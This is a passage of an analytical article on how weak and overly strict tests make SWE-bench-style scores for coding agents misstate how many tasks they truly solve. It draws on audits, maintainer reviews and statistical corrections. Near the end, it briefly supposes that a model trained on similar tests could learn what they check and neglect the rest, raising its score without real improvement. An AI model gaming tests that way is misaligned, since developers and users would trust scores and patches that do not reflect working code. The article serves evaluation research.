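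Some of the remaining 62 may be correct as well. Both versions illustrate incorrect fixes with the same Django task, number 32517 in Django's own tracker, which asks for a way to go through an `OrderedSet` in reverse. According to the paper, the reference patch reverses "the entire dictionary", the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, and the two produce entirely different outputs. But an `OrderedSet` stores its items as the keys of a dictionary, and when Python reverses a dictionary, it goes through the keys:

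```python
d = {"first": None, "second": None}

list(reversed(d))           # ['second', 'first']
list(reversed(d.keys()))    # ['second', 'first']
```

If the agent's patch does what the paper describes, it gives the same result as the reference patch and is correct. The two lines look different, so a reader who doesn't run them can easily believe they behave differently.

It is also doubtful that the nine patches that change other files or functions are all incorrect. A fix in an unexpected place deserves a close look because it may suppress a symptom and leave the cause. But the same bug can often be fixed in either of two functions, and only the program's behavior can show whether the choice was wrong.

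### What OpenAI asked the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified

Human reviewers checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but their checks were narrower than the benchmark's resulting reputation for good tests suggests. The *SWE-Bench+* paper, for example, describes it as a set of issues with "strong test cases".

Three developers reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks. They scored two possible problems from 0 to 3: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave a score of 2 or 3 on either question. At least one reviewer flagged the issue as too vague in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests as potentially unfair in 61.1%. Overall, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening.

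OpenAI's reviewers did not score whether a wrong solution could pass the tests. OpenAI instructed them to judge whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests", a condition that a test accepting every patch also meets. Reviewers could use a free-text field for other major problems to report tests that were easy to cheat, but they had to think of it themselves.

For example, OpenAI uses the `kernS` task from SymPy to illustrate a good task, even though a hard-coded answer would pass its new test. The reviewer gave the tests the best possible score because they check exactly the case in the issue and would "cover all possible solutions". That is a reasonable answer to the question of whether the tests would reject valid fixes, but it doesn't mention the new test's weakness.

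The screening could even have favored weak tests, since a test that checks very little will seldom reject a valid fix. *SWE-Bench+* provides limited evidence against this, as it found a lower share of suspect patches in Verified than in SWE-bench as a whole. But that comparison covers only one early agent, and clearer issues may have helped it write better patches regardless of the tests.

### Why an error rate of 5% to 10% can be compatible with many false acceptances

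Brand and Denain (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, reach a much more favorable conclusion in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They estimate that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks are faulty. They give two general reasons for confidence: maintainers had merged every fix, and three people had reviewed every task.

Brand and Denain based their estimate on tasks that agents failed, starting with the 85 out of 500 that none of the top five agents at the time had solved. They examined 40 of these for unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

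This method cannot detect weak tests. If a task's tests accept wrong patches, agents are more likely to "solve" it, and the task drops out of the sample. If a benchmark's tests accepted every patch, its error rate by this method would be zero, because no task would remain unsolved.

Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty, which they define as incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. They say separately that passing patches may contain new bugs, so scores may be too high. Their estimate therefore doesn't contradict the studies of false acceptances, and it isn't the overall error rate of the grading. Even for faulty tasks it now looks low, since OpenAI's 2026 audit of Verified found serious problems in 16% of the benchmark's tasks.

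Brand and Denain also disagree with *SWE-Bench+* about leaked solutions. They regard suggested fixes as a normal part of bug reports, because real users often include them and many projects ask for them. This is another reason not to count the 82 patches as wrong.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The July 2026 audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro included a category for weak tests. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

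In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and could run the tests and study the surrounding code. A researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis.

| Share of all 731 tasks | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
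|---|---|---|
| Broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Low-coverage tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The widely quoted 30% lies between the two results in the first row. The results in the second row correspond to about 30 and 69 tasks. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, and the engineers found more than twice as many as the other review did.

Even the engineers' figure is probably too low, because they never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records are good evidence of unfair tests, which reject reasonable patches for strange reasons, but they don't expose weak tests, because a wrong patch that passes is recorded as a success. If low-coverage tests were the main fault as often among the unflagged tasks as among the flagged ones, they would affect 24% of the benchmark instead of 9.4%. The true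 rate among the unflagged tasks could be higher or lower.

The 9.4% also leaves out some tasks with weak tests. Engineers could select several faults for a task, but the figure includes only tasks where low coverage was the most common choice. A task with both a misleading description and weak tests may be counted only under the misleading description.

A more basic difficulty is that missing checks are harder to see in tests than overly strict ones. An engineer can spot an overly strict check by reading it, for example when it requires a function name that the description never mentions. To notice a missing check, the engineer has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass. SWE-ABS, which writes such patches, strengthened the tests for 65% of the Pro tasks it examined. A few of its rejections may be unfair, but much of the gap between 65% and 9% comes from different thresholds. SWE-ABS needs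 only one rejected patch to count a task, whereas an engineer may reasonably consider a task usable even if its tests miss an unusual mistake.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR had four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review agent patches for 95 tasks. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the patches. According to METR's counts for each model, 265 of the 296 patches had passed the tests.

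The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would on GitHub, and gave the main reason for each rejection. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

The same maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68%. To allow for their strictness, METR divides every merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Agents' scores from the tests exceed their adjusted merge rates by an average of 24.2 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

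| Average for the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 57.6% |
| A maintainer would merge it | 22.7% |
| The same, adjusted for the human patches | 33.4% |

After the adjustment, about 42% of the passing patches would not be merged, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones. The maintainers didn't know the source of a patch, but they may have recognized some human patches, which were already in their projects, or the typical style of a model. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone would allow a true acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%, which puts the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

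### Wrong code and unwelcome code

Only some of these rejections are false acceptances by the tests. METR's maintainers chose between three main reasons:

- *core functionality*, if the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs;
- *breaks other code*, if it damages something unrelated;
- *code quality*, if it is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Better tests could in principle have caught the patches in the first two groups, but not those that maintainers rejected only for quality. The 42% is therefore well above the share of passing patches that they considered functionally wrong.

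The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks that had previously failed the tests passed, but with poor code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models.

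METR also asked how far each patch had progressed toward something the maintainer would merge. Counting every patch above 80% as a success narrows the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. Some rejections were evidently about finishing touches, but most of the gap remains. The remaining gap doesn't isolate functional errors, because badly organized code can also be far from mergeable.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) shows how much the standard for accepting a patch matters. METR staff read patches for 18 much larger tasks and looked for five kinds of failure: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting or typing problems, and other weaknesses in the code. They counted a patch as unmergeable if it had any of these failures. All but the first can occur in a patch that does exactly what the issue asks.

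The gap also differs between projects: after the adjustment, it is 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the high figure for pytest may reflect weak tests, high project standards or a strict reviewer. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch.

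METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, since better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and its newest model dates from September 2025. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this only suggestive, and the difference mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release.

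The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had *failed* the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This is much more reassuring than Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 23% of Verified tasks have overly strict tests, but METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and overly strict tests don't reject every valid patch.

### Turning reviewers' objections into tests

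Reviewers sometimes ask contributors to fix substantive problems that weren't part of the original bug. In one pull request for Pydantic, a library that checks data, a contributor added the requested feature by changing a public format that other programs used. The feature worked, but the reviewer pointed out that the change would break those programs and suggested adding a parameter instead.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Gate*, a benchmark based on requirements like this. They used a language model to extract requests from real code reviews and discarded those about naming, formatting or documentation, along with anything too vague to test. An AI agent then looked for a suitable place in another project, introduced a bug there and wrote one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. For every task, the agent also had to produce a patch that passes only the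 bug test and another that passes both, to show that a patch can fix the bug with or without meeting the requirement. The researchers inspected all 303 final tasks by hand.

In one task, a program that exports tables to the Stata statistics package's file format silently accepts a data type that the format doesn't support. According to the issue, the program should raise an explicit error. The additional requirement is that the error message name the unsupported type, so the user knows what to change.

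Four models attempted every task, once with the requirement in the instructions and once without it.

| Model | Patches that fix the bug, with the requirement stated | Of these, break the requirement | Same share when the requirement is not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 45.8% |
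| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | about 49% |

The 34.3% is the more meaningful result, because the agents knew what was required and still missed it. Many of the patches in the last column may be fine, because nobody had told the agents to put the data type in the error message. A hidden test for it would be the kind of overly strict test that rejects correct fixes in SWE-bench.

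The stronger models had particular trouble applying a fix beyond the reported case and properly releasing resources such as open files. Among patches that fixed the bug, 63% of GPT-5.5's applied the fix as widely as required, compared with 46% and 54% for the two middle models. Other studies call a patch that repairs only the reported case an incomplete fix, and reviewers find such patches in SWE-bench too.

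The 34.3% result shows that agents often miss requirements that reviewers care about and that a test can check. It does not estimate how often SWE-bench accepts wrong patches, because the researchers designed the first test in each task to leave such a requirement unchecked and kept only tasks where a natural fix could violate it. In an ordinary pull request, the developers' tests might cover the requirement, or there might be no such requirement.

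### How to check the readers

People are better than tests at deciding whether a difference from the reference patch matters. They are less reliable at predicting what code will do, as the reversed dictionary shows, and their standards vary. The reviewers in the PatchDiff study couldn't decide on two thirds of the patches they examined. If they had been forced to choose, the study would have produced a more definite percentage based on weaker evidence.

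Even fairly accurate readers can overstate the error rate when correct patches far outnumber wrong ones, as slightly too strict tests can. If 10% of passing patches are wrong, readers who catch 80% of those but also mark 10% of the correct ones as wrong would report an error rate of 17%.

A study can correct for this if it measures both how often readers reject good code and how often they accept faulty code. METR's human patches are a control for the first mistake, although some of those patches may have real faults. To measure the second, a study could mix in patches with known faults and count how many the readers miss. PROBE already has suitable patches for 211 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They pass the original tests but fail a validated new one, though someone would first need to confirm that the behavior in the new test is really required. If maintainers then missed the faults in a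 third of these patches, a study that relied on their reading would miss a similar share of faults of that kind.

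## What the error rate does to scores and rankings

A resolve rate includes incorrect patches that pass the tests and excludes correct patches that fail them. If we estimate how often each error occurs, we can use an agent's published score to estimate the share of tasks it actually solved, and see when the errors change which agent ranks first.

### From the published score to the true one

Suppose an agent submits one patch per task, and let

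- *q* be the share of its patches that are correct;
- *a* be the chance that the tests accept a wrong patch;
- *r* be the chance that the tests reject a correct one.

Of the correct patches, a share 1 − *r* pass. The other 1 − *q* of the patches are wrong, and a share *a* of those pass. The published score *s* is the sum of the two groups, which we can solve for *q*:

*s* = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

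*q* = (*s* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *r* − *a*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The share of passing patches that are wrong is (1 − *q*)*a* ÷ *s*.

TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, for example, passed 394 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (78.8%). Of those 394 patches, 311 still pass with the added tests from SWE-ABS, and 362 still pass with those from PROBE. For now, we treat each strengthened suite as the truth and assume that the original tests rejected no correct patches, so *r* is zero.

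| | SWE-ABS | PROBE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches that passed the original tests | 83 | 32 |
| Patches that failed the original tests | 106 | 106 |
| All wrong patches | 189 | 138 |
| *a* | 83 of 189 (44%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Share of passing patches that are wrong | 83 of 394 (21%) | 32 of 394 (8%) |

The last two rows divide the same number of wrong patches by different totals. This agent has far more passing patches than wrong ones, so *a* is much larger. Even when tests accept nearly half of all wrong patches, most passing patches can still be correct, as long as the agent rarely gets a patch wrong. If an agent got every patch wrong, all of its passing patches would be wrong, however small *a* was.

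### When the two errors cancel

SWE-ABS and PROBE re-examined only patches that had passed. Some of the 106 patches that failed are probably correct, because the original tests also reject valid fixes. Each correct one adds 0.2 points to the true score. The rough correction of Aggarwal and Hu's results gives a realistic estimate of about 33 wrongly rejected patches per agent, or about 990 across 30 agents.

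| Correct patches among the 106 failures | *r* and *a* with SWE-ABS | True score | *r* and *a* with PROBE | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% and 44% | 62.2% | 0% and 23% | 72.4% |
| 15 | 5% and 48% | 65.2% | 4% and 26% | 75.4% |
| 33 | 10% and 53% | 68.8% | 8% and 30% | 79.0% |

If, as in the bottom right corner, 32 wrong patches passed and 33 correct ones failed, the published score of 78.8% would be almost exactly right, even though the tests misjudged 65 patches. The 33 is an average and may not fit this agent, and some of SWE-ABS's 83 rejections may be mistakes. The evidence is compatible with a true score anywhere from the low sixties to the high seventies.

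The formula is also sensitive to errors in its inputs. Its denominator, 1 − *r* − *a*, is the difference between how often the tests accept correct patches and how often they accept wrong ones. If it is zero, passing the tests is no evidence that a patch is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that a small denominator magnifies every error in the other numbers, and that the corrected score can be less accurate than the uncorrected one. In the first SWE-ABS case, the denominator is 0.56. If *a* were 34% instead of 44%, the corrected score would rise from 62% to 68%.

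### When the order of the agents survives

If *a* and *r* are the same for every agent, the tests shrink the gap between any two agents but keep their order:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (1 − *r* − *a*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

With *a* at 30% and *r* at zero, a true gap of ten points appears as seven. The order can change only if the error rates differ between agents, as in this invented case with *r* at zero:

| | Tasks truly solved | *a* | Published score |
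|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 65% | 20% | 72% |
| Second agent | 60% | 40% | 76% |

The second agent solves fewer tasks, but more of its mistakes get through.

The rates do differ in practice. If we again take the SWE-ABS tests as the truth and set *r* to zero, the scores that Yu and colleagues list for the 30 leading agents give values of *a* from 27% (OpenHands with GPT-5) to 44% (TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code). The agent with the highest *a* also topped the leaderboard. We should partly expect this, because a high *a* raises an agent's published score and therefore its rank.

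All 30 agents changed rank under the SWE-ABS tests. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.82. An appendix gives 0.79, and calculating it from the listed ranks gives about 0.83. The number of rank changes makes the reordering look larger than it was. The agents started within 8.4 points of one another, with several ties, so tiny changes in score were enough to reorder them. Even UTBoost's tests, which barely lowered the scores, changed the rank of 24 agents, although the correlation was still 0.98.

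Some agents moved many places under SWE-ABS, however. A version of TRAE from June 2025 fell from 7th to 18th, and Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models with one simple agent. The models' original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and only 12 changed rank, none by more than three places. The correlation between their listed ranks before and after is 0.99. Weak tests can easily decide the order of the leaders, but they barely affect a comparison between a strong model and a poor one.

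Li and colleagues found smaller changes in rank when they applied PROBE's tests to ten agents. The top four kept their order, and no agent moved more than three places. Eight agents appear in both studies, so we can check whether the two sets of tests agree. The numbers in brackets are ranks among these eight.

| Agent | Original score | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% (1) | 72.4% (1) | 62.2% (4) |
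| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% (2) | 71.4% (2) | 65.4% (1) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% (3) | 68.8% (6) | 61.2% (6) |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (3) | 69.4% (3) | 63.8% (2) |
| ACoder | 76.4% (5) | 69.0% (5) | 61.8% (5) |
| Warp | 75.6% or 75.8% (6) | 69.4% (3) | 62.4% (3) |
| TRAE, June 2025 | 75.2% (7) | 66.2% (8) | 58.0% (8) |
| Harness AI | 74.8% (8) | 67.8% (7) | 60.4% (7) |

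Apart from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, the agents rank in the same order under both sets of tests, with one tie under PROBE. Warp moves above ACoder and Atlassian in both rankings. This suggests that the new rankings reflect real differences between the patches. But both studies re-scored the same patches, so we can't infer from their agreement whether the agents would finish in this order if they attempted the tasks again.

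Measuring *a* once and using it to correct every agent's score can give badly wrong results. Llama 4 Scout passes 8.0% of the tasks, and correcting its score with the 44% we found for TRAE gives an impossible solve rate of −64%. Errors are harder to notice when the corrected scores look plausible. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions graded by a third model, which caught mistakes much more reliably in one model's answers than in the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates led to the conclusion, with high confidence, that the better model was worse.

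### How large a gap has to be

Even perfect tests would leave some doubt about the order, because 500 tasks are only a sample of the work that an agent might do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate *s* on *n* tasks:

*standard error* = √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

A score of 78.8% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 75% to 82%. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but 231 of the 500 come from Django. Miller shows that related questions can make the true standard error much larger, by a factor of three in one reading benchmark. The 1.8 points therefore probably understates the uncertainty about how an agent would do on other projects.

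If two agents attempted different tasks, their errors would combine to give the difference between their scores a standard error of about 2.6 points. But agents on a leaderboard attempt the same tasks, which allows a paired comparison. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't affect the gap, so we can look only at tasks where the results differ. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if each of those tasks were equally likely to go either way.

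TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code originally passed seven more tasks than live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. How much this means depends on how many tasks they disagree on. Here are two possibilities:

| Only the first agent passes | Only the second agent passes | Gap | Chance of a split this uneven between equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.4 points | 2% |
| 45 | 38 | 1.4 points | 51% |

The second row is more typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared all pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. At these agents' scores, that means two agents disagree on roughly 84 tasks. A gap then has to be about 3.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and five agents were closer than that to the original leader. Under SWE-ABS, the original leader fell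 to fifth, 3.2 points behind the new leader, a gap that chance could also explain.

Part of this uncertainty arises because agents don't produce the same patch every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings on all of SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words didn't help, because there are still small numerical differences in how computers run the model. Two attempts at django-9296 were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first ended with a patch that broke Python's syntax, and the second solved the task.

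Averaging several runs reduces this part of the error. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement reliably, but detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. On 500 tasks, 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per agent, and the group acknowledges that the cost is a problem for academic laboratories.

Running a benchmark more times does not change *a* or *r*. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the mean of five runs with a 95% interval, which for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro is 56.5% ± 1.6 points. This is better than publishing a single run, but the interval measures uncertainty in the rate at which patches pass the tests, and the rate at which they are correct could easily lie outside it.

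### Harder benchmarks and rising scores

A benchmark is hard if agents seldom write a correct patch, and its tests are strong if they reject the wrong ones. Making the tasks harder lowers *q* but doesn't by itself change *a*. It does produce more wrong patches, so the same tests do more damage. With *a* at 20% and *r* at zero:

| Tasks truly solved | Published score | Share of passing patches that are wrong |
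|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 5% |
| 40% | 52% | 23% |
| 10% | 28% | 64% |

A harder benchmark therefore needs stronger tests to be equally trustworthy. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't seem to have stronger tests. The best system Yu and colleagues evaluated on it scored only 45.9%, but most of the tasks they sampled had weak tests.

The table keeps *a* fixed, and this is unrealistic for agents of very different ability. From the scores of the 29 models that used the same simple agent, again with *r* at zero and SWE-ABS as the truth, we can calculate *a* for each:

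| Model | Original score | With SWE-ABS | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 32% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 39% |

The tests are the same in every row, so *a* depends on the agent as well as the tests. This is probably because a weak model's wrong patches are often so wrong that any test rejects them, while a strong model's are more often almost correct. The share of passing patches that are wrong is between 21% and 34% for all 29 models, so reducing every score by about a quarter is a much better rough correction than assuming the same *a* for every model. The narrow range also explains why their ranking hardly changed.

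An increase in *a* makes progress look faster than it is. From GPT-4o to Claude 4.5 Opus, the score rose by 51.2 points with the original tests but by 41.2 with the SWE-ABS tests, about a fifth less. If *a* had stayed constant, the weak tests would have made the gain look smaller than it was.

Training could raise *a* further, since a model rewarded for passing similar tests may learn what such tests usually check and neglect the rest. If the model still solves 60% of the tasks but *a* goes from 30% to 40%, its score rises from 72% to 76% with no real improvement. Yu and colleagues suggest that such training explains the many incomplete fixes in their sample, but they did not test this. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with and without stricter tests, the models wrote patches of similar quality, so the effect may be small. A fall in *r* can also raise scores without real improvement,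 for example if newer models have memorized the function names that overly strict tests require.

### What a published score should come with

Most proposals for better reporting rely on information that benchmark operators already have or could collect. Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models with its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' results. Wang explains why one error bar per model isn't enough. Two versions of the same agent may pass and fail nearly all the same tasks, so a small gap between them can be stronger evidence of a real difference than a larger gap between unrelated agents. If operators published each agent's result on every task, anyone could make these comparisons with very little effort.

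Estimates of *a* and *r* cost more, because someone has to judge patches that failed as well as patches that passed. It isn't necessary to judge them all. Suppose reviewers read 60 of an agent's 394 passing patches and find 48 correct (80%), then read 30 of its 106 failures and find 6 correct (20%). The estimated true score is

0.788 × 80% + 0.212 × 20% ≈ 67%

This avoids dividing by a small number and doesn't rely on another agent's error rates. But 90 careful reviews give a standard error of about four points, which is too large to separate the leading agents, and the reviewers will also make mistakes. A sample this size is more useful for checking whether a headline score is roughly right than for ranking agents.

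In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's operators did to keep solutions out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the operators would publish a second score for that part. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate such a score for SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI has not published its labels for individual tasks.

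Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't say what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. Companies have a good reason to keep such tasks secret, because published tasks can end up in training data. But they could still publish the number of tasks, the review procedure and the measured error rates without revealing any tests.

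A second score that excludes 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks would be less precise, with the standard error of an 80% score rising from about 1.5 to 1.8 points. A more serious risk is that an audit focused on failed tasks removes only the overly strict tests, which raises the "clean" score whether or not the agents' passing patches are correct. Ganhotra's summary of what went wrong with Verified lists overly strict tests and leaked solutions but not weak tests, so an audit trail should record whether anyone looked for wrong patches that pass.

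Maintainers could also add stronger tests and release the result as a new version of the benchmark. SWE-ABS cost $2.50 per task, or about $1,250 for all of Verified. Re-scoring old submissions only requires running the new tests on stored patches. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so each score needs a version number. Jarmak lists what to record for a comparison, including the versions of the model, the tasks and the grading program, the exact prompts, and the agent's tools and permissions.

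The main objection to new versions is that their scores are hard to compare with older ones, especially if companies don't release the patches behind the older scores. New tests can also unfairly favor later agents. UTBoost and TestJack find weak tests by examining patches from existing agents, so their tests are best at catching the mistakes those agents made and may miss different mistakes by later agents. PROBE avoids this bias because it starts from variants of the reference patch. With any method, maintainers would need to check the tests again as new agents arrive, and the stronger tests could reject more correct patches if nobody measures *r* at the same time.
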